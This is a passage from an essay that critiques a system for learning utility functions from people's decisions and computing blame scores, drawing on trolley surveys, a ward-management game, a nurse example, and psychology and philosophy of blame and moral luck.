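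Hammond and Belle take this as further evidence that the players' reported strategies had very little to do with their results. The mathematics of the regression supports them. Suppose strategy makes no difference at all to the ratings. On one level, let p₁ to p₁₀ be the probabilities of the ten ratings, and w₁ to w₁₀ their weights. Every strategy then has the same expected utility:

S = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p₁₀w₁₀

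The regression fits each strategy's expected utility to the share of players who chose it. Here all the strategies have the same expected utility, S, so the best fit sets S near the average share. Many sets of weights give the same S and fit the choices equally well, so only the penalty on large weights distinguishes between them.

Raising a weight wᵢ slightly increases S in proportion to pᵢ, and increases the penalty in proportion to wᵢ. The penalty for reaching a given S is therefore smallest when wᵢ/pᵢ is the same for every rating. Solving for the weights gives

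wᵢ = pᵢ / (K × (p₁² + … + p₁₀²) + λ)

where K is the number of strategies and λ is the strength of the penalty. The denominator is the same for every rating, so the weights are proportional to the frequencies. The players' choices don't appear in the formula at all, because the shares always add up to 1, whichever strategies people prefer.

So these weights are almost no evidence of what players wanted, even where they look right. The weights for timeliness were in the correct order because higher timeliness ratings were more common. If most players had finished late, the system would have given higher weights to lower timeliness ratings, as if players preferred to be late.

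A context-dependent function can make this failure worse. In a simpler game with only a good and a bad rating, where strategy again makes no difference, players might get the good rating 90% of the time on an easy level and 30% on a hard one. If each level has its own weights, the good rating gets nine times the weight of the bad one on the easy level, but less than half its weight on the hard level. Somebody could wrongly conclude that people stop caring about success when a game gets difficult.

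A fixed function has to use the same two weights, g and b, on both levels. To fit both, 0.9g + 0.1b must equal 0.3g + 0.7b, which is possible only if g = b. Apart from a small effect of the penalty, the two ratings get the same weight. That isn't what players want either, but at least it doesn't invent a preference that changes from level to level. (If the two levels had nearly the same ratings, the fixed function would copy the frequencies too.)

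The same thing could happen with the ward's records if they covered only decisions that hardly affect anyone, such as which room a nurse visits first. Before interpreting any weights, a manager should check whether the recorded decisions change the outcomes. Players in the game had also reported their happiness, which is a more direct source of utilities. One could compare the average happiness after each rating with the learned weights.

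The blame scores from the game are tiny, as expected if strategy hardly matters. A player's blame for missing the top timeliness rating is 0.002 for not sharing tasks evenly and 0 for not assigning them at random. If the strategies lead to almost the same ratings, their costs are almost the same too, so the mitigation factor is close to 1 and the blame is close to δ. Reversing every utility in the model would therefore hardly change the score.

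### The trolley survey

In the third experiment, Hammond and Belle asked people what they would do about a runaway trolley with one of six "characters" on the main track and another on the side track. The characters were one person, five people, 100 people, and the participant's pet, best friend and family, which makes 30 arrangements. Each participant answered for all 30, so the 360 responses imply only 12 participants.

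If the participant does nothing, whoever is on the main track dies. Flipping a switch diverts the trolley onto the side track 60% of the time. Pushing whoever is on the side track in front of the trolley stops it 80% of the time. Jumping in front of the trolley always saves everyone else. In the 2018 version, Hammond and Belle add that participants knew these odds in advance.

They chose a fixed utility function because they didn't expect the value of someone's life to depend on which track he was on. This was sensible, because the fixed function has only seven weights, one for each character and one for the participant, while a context-dependent function could have had 210, seven for each of the 30 arrangements. Only two characters are present in each arrangement, so 120 of those weights would have made no difference, but the other 90 would have had to be estimated from just 12 responses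 per arrangement.

The only outcomes in the model are who survives, so it can't represent an objection to pushing people. If the character on the main track is worth more than the other, pushing always has a higher expected utility than flipping the switch, because pushing works more often. The proportional rule then predicts that more people will push than flip the switch. Adding "the participant pushed someone" to the outcomes could avoid this while keeping the utility function fixed.

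The model's most likely decision matched the majority's choice in all 30 arrangements. This tests the learned probabilities, which can differ freely between arrangements, so it doesn't show that the seven weights are right. To check the weights, Hammond and Belle compared them with how often each character survived, and found a close match. They admit that this comparison favours their system, because the weights come from the same decisions and outcomes as the survival rates.

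The survival rates expected from random choices show how weak the check is. If all the participants chose at random, a character on the main track would survive with probability (0 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1)/4 = 0.6, and one on the side track with probability (1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 1)/4 = 0.65. Each character is equally often on either track, so all six would have a survival rate of 0.625. The participant dies only by jumping, so his rate would be 0.75. Rescaling the seven rates to add up to 1 gives 0.139 for each character and 0.167 for the participant.

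Without a penalty, the regression would learn seven equal weights from these random choices, each 0.143 after the same rescaling. The weights and the survival rates would be close even though nobody had expressed any values. A better test would be to learn the weights from 20 of the arrangements and use them to predict people's choices in the other ten.

### Blame on the tracks

The most interesting blame scores come from an example in which the participant can't tell whether the small group on the side track is five strangers or his own family. The main track has 100 people on it. Hammond and Belle calculated the scores for two probabilities that the small group is his family, with N = 1.

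| Probability that the family is on the side track | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the family's deaths if he flips the switch | 0.264 | 0.554 |
| Blame for the 100 deaths if he does nothing | 0.153 | 0.110 |

Both changes are in the expected direction. Flipping the switch is more dangerous to his family if they are more likely to be there. Doing nothing is easier to excuse, because he would probably lose more by diverting the trolley.

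But only the probabilities have changed, not the utility function, so these changes don't show that anything has a different value in a different context. For example, suppose a participant very devoted to his family values them at 0.8, five strangers at 0.2 and 100 people at 0.4 (these values are invented), and can only do nothing or flip the switch. If the probability that his family is on the side track is 0.3, the people there have an expected value of 0.38. That is less than the value of the 100 people, so flipping the switch has no extra cost, and his blame for doing nothing is 0.6. If the probability is 0.6, their expected value is 0.56. Flipping the switch then has an extra cost of 0.6 × (0.56 − 0.4) = 0.096, and his blame falls to 0.6 × 0.904 = 0.54.

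The published blame scores, 0.264 in the first case and 0.554 in the second, seem too high. Since the switch works 60% of the time, flipping it kills the family with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 in the first case and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the second. Blame can't exceed δ, so the scores should be at most 0.18 and 0.36. Perhaps the system estimated the switch's reliability from the survey data, in which few people may have flipped it when their family was on the side track.

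That wouldn't explain the scores for doing nothing, though. Jumping in front of the trolley would certainly have saved the 100 people, so δ is 1 for that comparison. The extra cost of jumping is at most the value of the participant's own life. In another example, Hammond and Belle set N at 0.762, which they describe as 1.1 times the highest expected utility of any act, so that utility must be about 0.69. Doing nothing always leaves the participant alive, so his life can't be worth more than 0.69. His blame for the 100 deaths should then be at least 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, about twice the larger of the published scores.

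The comparison with jumping also shouldn't depend on who is on the side track, because the people there survive whether he jumps or does nothing. The scores for inaction make more sense if jumping wasn't an option, but they are still too low. If pushing is an option, δ is 0.8, and even if the people on the side track were worth 1 and the 100 people were worth nothing, his blame would be 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16. The example illustrates well how uncertainty affects blame, but its numbers need to be recalculated.

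The example with N = 0.762 fits the set-up. Five people are on the main track and one is on the side track, and the participant flips the switch. Compared with doing nothing, he gets no blame if the five die, since they would certainly have died otherwise. His overall score is 0.307 because he could have jumped. Jumping would have reduced the probability of their deaths by 0.4, so to give that score, the mitigation factor must be about 0.77 and the extra cost of jumping about 0.18. If N were 1, as in the family example, his score would be 0.33.

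### Comparisons still to make

Most of these checks on blame would succeed with almost any utility function. In each experiment, Hammond and Belle report a score of zero for an act that made the bad outcome no more likely than the alternative did, and the formula guarantees that result for any utilities. The other scores for the tests and the management strategies seem to reflect mainly differences in δ. Only the trolley scores depend much on the learned values, and these include the ones that don't fit the set-up.

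Hammond and Belle also never fitted a fixed and a context-dependent function to the same data, so we can't tell from their experiments which is better. The management game would be poorly suited to this comparison because the choices reveal so little about the players' values. A larger trolley survey would be more useful. Researchers could fit both functions to some participants' answers and see which better predicts the others' answers. They could also compare the two sets of blame scores, which may differ even if both functions predict almost equally well.

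The work is best seen as a demonstration that a program can produce blame scores from records. *Knowledge representation and acquisition for ethical AI*, an overview article, likewise describes the results it reports as preliminary.

The human data consist of people's decisions in the trolley survey and the game, along with the players' reports of how they felt. Nobody rated how much blame anyone deserved, although Hammond and Belle mention comparing the system with human judgement in the abstract of the journal version. They think it would be very difficult to measure how correct their scores are without an extensive survey of people's opinions, which they didn't conduct.

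## Comparing the scores with how people blame

A survey would have to ask people how much they blame the nurse on each evening. Their ratings would not share a scale with the scores, but they could show whether blame drops sharply when her child is hurt, as it does with a context-dependent utility function (from 0.36 to 0.16), or stays the same, as it does with a fixed one. Psychologists have run several experiments roughly like this, changing the circumstances but not the act. But some psychologists asked whether the act was permissible, and others asked how responsible the person was or how much blame he deserved, and the answers to these questions can differ.

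### Saving a brother

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) gave 100 people stories about a man called Hank, who diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track. The stories covered 11 combinations of people on the two tracks, with each track holding one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, and whether he did it in order to kill whoever was on the side track.

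Participants judged it highly impermissible to save one stranger by killing two. They judged it permissible when the one person was Hank's brother, but less so as the number of strangers on the side track grew.

The 2018 blame formula also gives Hank less blame when he saves his brother. Suppose losing his brother would be a burden of 0.8 to him, a stranger's death would be a burden of 0.1, and N is 1. The two people on the side track die only if he throws the switch, so δ is 1. His blame for their deaths is 0.2 if he saves his brother and 0.9 if he saves a stranger.

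Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explain this differently. In their model, an observer tries to infer why Hank threw the switch. If he values all lives equally, he had no good reason to sacrifice two people for one, so he may have wanted the two dead. If he values loved ones more, he had an innocent reason. The model predicts how permissible people will find the act, with a weight of 0.8 on how unlikely it is that he intended harm and 0.2 on the number of lives saved minus the number lost.

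The second part counts the brother as one life, like anyone else. His special value to Hank affects permissibility only by making an innocent explanation more plausible. The model's permissibility score is 0.73 if an observer thinks there is a 0.1 chance that Hank meant to harm the two people, and 0.10 if the observer thinks the chance is 0.9, although the same number of people die.

The model fits the participants' answers closely, with a correlation of 0.97. But it has several adjustable parameters, and the researchers compared it only with versions that used intention alone or the number of lives alone. They didn't test a model in which losing a brother counts as a greater loss, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also measured permissibility rather than blame, and people may blame someone for a permissible act done for a bad reason.

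### Killing under orders

Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, asked students about a man called Bill, whose wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers order Bill to shoot Frank, and he does. In one version, Bill had already decided to kill Frank and shoots him without reluctance. In the other, Bill had decided to forgive Frank and is horrified by what he has to do.

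The researchers also varied the pressure on Bill. Under moderate constraint, the three hijackers are nervous and troops have surrounded the plane, so he could stall or try to fight back. Under high constraint, eight armed men threaten to kill Bill, Frank and ten other passengers if he refuses. In the most extreme version, the hijackers inject him with a drug that lets them control his arm while he watches. Students rated their agreement with "Bill is responsible for Frank's death" from 1 to 7.

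| | Moderate constraint | High constraint | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill wants to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Bill does not want to | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

A separate group gave an average rating of 6.44 when Bill shot Frank with no hijackers involved. So people hold someone less responsible when circumstances leave him little choice, but more responsible if he wanted to do it anyway.

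The 2018 formula can't explain the second effect. Under high constraint, Frank will die whether Bill shoots or refuses. If Bill believes the threat, δ is 0, and so is his blame. With the drug he has no alternative, so his blame is again 0. Adding his hatred of Frank to the utility function doesn't change this, because the result is still multiplied by a δ of 0.

These are ratings of responsibility. Woolfolk and colleagues also combined four other questions into a scale of "blameworthiness", on which Bill scored higher when he wanted to kill Frank and lower when he was under more constraint. But the scale doesn't separate blame from wrongness, because the four questions were whether Bill was to blame, whether he acted wrongly, whether he acted properly and whether he should feel guilty.

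The experiments were also small, with 72 and 48 participants, which leaves only about eight people for each version with the drug. Even the reluctant, drugged Bill scored 2.25, and the researchers suspect that some people avoid the bottom of the scale. The Bill who wanted to kill Frank had also planned a murder before the hijacking, so participants may have been blaming him for that plan too. The move from moderate to high constraint changed Frank's chances, Bill's options and the number of lives at stake all at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop in responsibility came from the worse consequences of refusing.

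### Wrongness, blame and punishment

According to *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008), people judge whether an act is wrong or permissible mainly by the actor's mental states. When they assign blame and punishment, they also consider whether the actor caused harm. Someone who tries to hurt another person and fails may therefore seem to have acted just as wrongly as someone who succeeds, but receive less blame.

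The formula for the nurse's blame uses only the probabilities before she acts, so if she leaves on an ordinary evening, her score is 0.36 whether or not the patient falls. People would probably say that leaving was equally wrong in both cases but blame her more if he fell. A researcher comparing the ordinary evening with the one when her child is hurt should therefore have the patient fall on both evenings or on neither.

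*Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people judge wrongdoers. It describes two ways a severe harm leads to harsher judgments, which Kneer and Machery found in *No luck for moral luck*. People infer that the person was more careless, and they also impose a harsher penalty than this inference can explain. The formula could partly represent the first effect. If seeing the patient fall makes people think that leaving raised the risk by 0.6 rather than 0.4, the nurse's blame rises from 0.36 to 0.54. People may be wrong about the risk, but we can trace the change in blame to their estimate of it.

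A person's reason for acting can affect these estimates too. Kupfer and colleagues cite a study by Mark Alicke in which a driver has an accident while speeding home to hide an anniversary present or cocaine. People attributed worse mental states, such as recklessness, to the driver with the cocaine, though he had driven the same way. Similarly, people who hear that the nurse left to watch television may assume that she paid less attention to the patient's chart. If they blame her more than the nurse whose child was hurt, that alone doesn't show that they used a context-dependent utility function. The researcher should also ask them how likely they think a fall was and how hard they think it would have been for her to stay.

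### What an act reveals about someone's values

In the blame formula, utility determines how much an agent would have given up by choosing an alternative. But an observer can also infer from an act what the agent values, and blame the agent for those values. This second role for utility could explain why Bill's hatred of Frank mattered even when Bill had no choice.

In *Lucky or clever?*, Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) proposed that people judge someone's responsibility by what an act reveals about the person and how close it came to making the difference to the outcome. They tested this with scenarios about goalkeepers trying to save penalties, game show contestants trying to win money and gardeners trying to make flowers bloom. They found that whether a surprising act earns more or less credit depends on whether it suggests that the person will do well or badly in future. For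 example, a goalkeeper who saves a penalty by diving the unexpected way may have spotted something clever, or he may have guessed poorly and been lucky.

*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this model on votes in five-person political committees. If a politician votes against her party, and her colleagues' votes don't suggest a good reason, her own preferences probably explain her vote. In the first experiment, 40 people judged how surprising and how important one politician's vote was in each of 27 scenarios. The model's predictions of surprise correlated at 0.98 with their average ratings, although party membership alone did nearly as well, at 0.95.

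Langenhoff and colleagues predicted importance using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which here depends on how many other votes would have to change to make the politician's vote decisive. This didn't fully predict people's judgments. People thought a deciding vote was about 22 points more important, on a 100-point scale, when it was the only vote in favour than when all five members had to vote in favour. So the researchers also used the number of people who had contributed to the outcome.

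These ratings of surprise and importance predicted how responsible a second group held the politicians. In later experiments with moral issues, such as corporal punishment in schools, importance mattered more for judgments of responsibility and surprise mattered more for judgments of wrongness. This fits Cushman's finding that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on what was in the person's mind.

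Their model adds the effects of surprise and importance, while the 2018 formula multiplies δ by the mitigation factor. Under the 2018 formula, if the nurse leaves the patient unguarded, her child's injury lowers her score by 0.20, from 0.36 to 0.16. If a second nurse is sitting near the bed, the injury lowers it by only 0.05, from 0.09 to 0.04. An additive model predicts the same reduction in both cases, provided that the injury makes her leaving less surprising by the same amount. A researcher could test this difference by describing all four evenings to people and comparing how much they blame the nurse with the two predictions.

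### Judging the nurse from one evening

Suppose a ward manager thinks a new nurse is equally likely to be caring or uncaring. Caring nurses leave early on 10% of ordinary evenings and on 80% of evenings when their child is hurt. Uncaring nurses leave on 60% and 90%. If she leaves on an ordinary evening, Bayes' rule gives

probability that she is uncaring = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

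If she leaves when her child is hurt, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The manager therefore learns very little about her when she leaves in an emergency, because nearly everyone would do it. At first, the manager thinks there is a 35% chance that she will leave on any given ordinary evening. That estimate rises to 53% after she leaves on an ordinary evening, but only to 36% after she leaves to help her child.

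These predictions assume that her values are stable. If her values each evening were unrelated to those of the evening before, the manager could still conclude that she was probably uncaring *tonight*, but the chance that she will leave on the next ordinary evening would stay at 35%, whatever she did tonight. If she is equally likely to keep tonight's values or to have them drawn again at random, the probability that she will be uncaring next time is 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.68.

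Stable values require a stable rule connecting circumstances to values, but the utility of "at home" can vary from evening to evening. Even caring nurses leave much more often when their child is hurt, presumably because being at home matters more to them then. The rule could be a context-dependent function that stays the same from one week to the next, or a fixed function that includes "child comforted" in the outcome. The inference fails only if U(O;X) may take any value in each new context.

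### Ill will and indifference

Philosophers have long connected blame with what an act expresses. In 1962 P. F. Strawson pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. On his account, resentment responds to the ill will or indifference that people show us, and an excuse works by showing that the person had neither.

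Nomy Arpaly similarly holds that people deserve blame for a wrong act to the extent that it comes from ill will or a lack of concern for what matters morally, even if they don't realise that they are acting badly. A nurse may believe that she is entitled to go home early and still show indifference to her patient by leaving.

We can use the numbers from the earlier sections to work out how little a nurse who leaves must care about the patient's safety. Leaving raises the chance of a fall by 0.4. If being at home is worth 0.1 to her and she always chooses what she values more, she will leave only if she values his safety at less than 0.25, since 0.4 times 0.25 is 0.1. The judge thinks she should value it at 0.4, so by the judge's standard the nurse cares too little.

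If being at home is worth 0.6 because her child is hurt, leaving shows only that she values the patient's safety at less than 1.5. She could care about him more than three times as much as the judge requires and still leave. But a judge who valued being at home at 0.1 on both evenings would have to conclude that she was indifferent to her patient when she went to her child. A judge using a fixed function that leaves the child out of the outcome can therefore underestimate what she would have given up by staying and misread her motives.

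The two roles of utility can also conflict. The man with the new shoes valued them highly, which excuses him if we use that value to measure what he stood to lose, but counts against him as evidence of what he cares about.

The probability that someone is uncaring shouldn't be used as a blame score, though. Most of the 0.53 for the nurse whose child was hurt comes from the 0.5 the manager started with, and it would be unfair to blame her for a suspicion that her act barely supports. People can also act out of character. A nurse who has cared for her patients for twenty years can still show indifference one evening and deserve blame for it, even if it never happens again.

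The case of the drugged Bill is hard to explain if ordinary blame exactly follows Strawson's or Arpaly's account. His hatred of Frank is real, but it doesn't cause the shooting, so the shooting doesn't express it. People still held him more responsible than the Bill who had forgiven Frank, perhaps because they were judging the man rather than what he did.

### Circumstances that observers miss

Isserow (2024) argues in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow* that circumstances can at least partly excuse people, and that we are bad at noticing when they do. This gives us reason to doubt that people's judgments of blame are reliable, so the utility function that best reproduces them may not be the right one to choose.

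In one of her examples, someone walking her dog gets a call from her boss, who threatens to fire her unless she comes to the office. She has a mild panic attack and hurries off, leaving the dog's mess on a neighbour's lawn. In another, a jogger who has just heard that a relative is sick runs past an old man struggling to pick up his wallet. She sees him but is too distracted to realise he needs help.

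These excuses don't depend on the value of the outcome. The panic attack weakens the dog-walker's control, and the jogger is unaware of the old man's difficulty. Increasing the value of getting to the office or finishing the run would misrepresent these excuses. Suppose the nurse panics when she hears about her child, and it never occurs to her to phone a colleague. If phoning counts as one of her options, her blame is 0.285. A judge who thinks panic made this option unavailable to her can remove it, which lowers her blame to 0.16 without changing any utilities.

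Isserow argues that observers miss such things, citing studies in which people attributed others' behaviour to their personal characteristics even when the situation explained it better. In one, researchers randomly assigned people to give speeches for or against Fidel Castro. Listeners who knew this still attributed the views in the speeches to the speakers. In Bayesian terms, Castro's supporters and opponents were equally likely to be assigned a speech in his favour, so hearing one should not have changed the listeners' beliefs about the speaker's views. In another study, mock jurors took a confession as a sign of guilt even though they knew it was coerced.

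A manager who knows only that the nurse left can easily make a similar mistake. Suppose children get hurt on one evening in ten. If the manager assumes it was an ordinary evening, the probability that the nurse is uncaring is 0.86. If he allows for the chance of an emergency, it is 0.79. Because nurses are more likely to leave in emergencies, the fact that the nurse left raises the chance that this was one from 10% to 21%.

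Someone could object that we are too easy on ourselves rather than too hard on others. Isserow allows that we may be both, but replies that the Castro speeches and the coerced confessions show that we do make mistakes about other people. She also notes that Bertram Malle, in a review, questioned how general the effect is. The evidence is better for bad behaviour, which is the kind that matters for blame, than for behaviour in general. We tend to attribute our own bad behaviour to our circumstances and other people's to their characters.

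Woolfolk's participants held Bill less responsible when he was under more pressure, so I think people do consider circumstances when someone describes them clearly. The speeches and confessions show that people can make too little allowance for circumstances, but not how much more blame they assign as a result. If the error is large, a fixed utility function could match people's ratings better than a context-dependent one simply because neither the function nor the ratings account for the child's injury, and that match wouldn't be a reason to prefer the fixed function.

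### When people consider someone's reasons

Kupfer and colleagues argue that people try to find out what a wrongdoer intended or believed only when understanding the person seems worth the effort and the social risk. Learning why a colleague left helps someone judge whether she will be reliable in future. But someone who mainly wants to deter nurses from leaving may find it easier to punish everyone who does.

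People under a heavy mental load can still recognise that a harm was accidental, but they judge it more harshly than they otherwise would. People also judge relatives and friends more leniently than strangers for the same wrongdoing, and in one American study, strong political partisans gave opponents less credit for a good excuse than they gave their own side. The nurse's best friend and a busy stranger could therefore know the same facts about the evening and blame her to very different degrees.

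Societies also seem to differ in how much weight they give to a wrongdoer's mental states. In one comparison, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave them more weight than people in eight small-scale societies did. But the weight varied with the type of act in every society, so we can't divide societies into those that care about intentions and those that don't.

Laws vary in the same way. Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, but strict-liability offences require little or no proof of one. A hospital could similarly give a written warning to every nurse who leaves a patient alone, whatever the reason. Such a rule might be easy to apply and might prevent falls. But warning the nurse whose child was hurt would not show that anyone thought she deserved as much blame as the nurse who went home to watch television.

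Kupfer and colleagues attribute this variation to an evolved system that weighs costs and benefits. This is plausible, but almost any result could fit it if researchers can decide afterwards what the costs and benefits were. Kupfer and colleagues also say that few studies have directly tested whether a wrongdoer's relationship to the observer changes how the observer sees the wrongdoer's mental states. Whatever its cause, the variation complicates calibrating a blame score, because the researcher has to decide whether to use judgments from people in a hurry, from the nurse's friends, or from strangers with plenty of time and nothing at stake. The strangers seem best for a score that is supposed to be fair.

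### Two people with the same values

Circumstances also determine who gets the chance to do wrong. Suppose that two nurses care equally little about their patients, and each would go home to watch television if she could leave unseen. On Monday, the ward manager happens to be standing by the door, so the first nurse stays. On Tuesday, nobody is there, and the second nurse leaves. The second nurse's blame is 0.36, while the first has done nothing to be blamed for, although the only difference between them is where the manager was standing.

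Thomas Nagel called this moral luck. In his example, a man who became a concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man, who left Germany on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly in Argentina, might have become such an officer if he had stayed.

Nagel's problem is that we seem to think people shouldn't be blamed more or less because of things they don't control, yet we judge them for what they actually did, which depends heavily on the situations they happened to face. If we discount everything outside a person's control, including results, circumstances and the upbringing that shaped her character, there may be nothing left to judge.

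The 2018 formula reduces the effect of this luck, since the second nurse's score is the same whether or not her patient falls. But the formula scores acts, so it can't assign the first nurse blame for an act she never performed.

Michael Zimmerman replies to Nagel by separating how much someone is to blame from how many things she is to blame for. If two assassins fire at their victims and a passing bird stops one of the bullets, only one assassin is to blame for a death, but Zimmerman thinks the two are equally blameworthy. He extends this to someone who would freely have shot but never had the opportunity. On his view, the first nurse is just as blameworthy as the second, although she is not to blame for any particular act.

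One way to express this idea in numbers is to average a nurse's blame over the evenings she might have faced. Say that one evening in ten is an emergency, and that nobody is watching the door. An uncaring nurse leaves on 60% of ordinary evenings, with a blame score of 0.36 each time, and on 90% of emergencies, with a score of 0.16. Her average is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.21

The same calculation for a caring nurse gives 0.05. Each nurse now has the same score whichever evening she happens to get.

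But somebody has to choose which evenings to include. Most people would do something terrible in *some* circumstances, so if we include every possible situation, nearly everyone may deserve a lot of blame. If we include only likely situations, luck affects blame again, because where someone was born and what job she could get affect which situations she is likely to face.

Zimmerman's reply also requires there to be a fact about what the first nurse would have done if the manager had been elsewhere. If her values are stable, they may determine this, at least roughly. If her utilities could take any value in a situation she never faced, nothing about her would determine whether she would have left. Even if her values are stable, the manager has only seen her finish her shift, so he has no good grounds for blaming her. When he deals with the second nurse, he can still remember that some of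 the colleagues who have never left early may only have lacked the opportunity.
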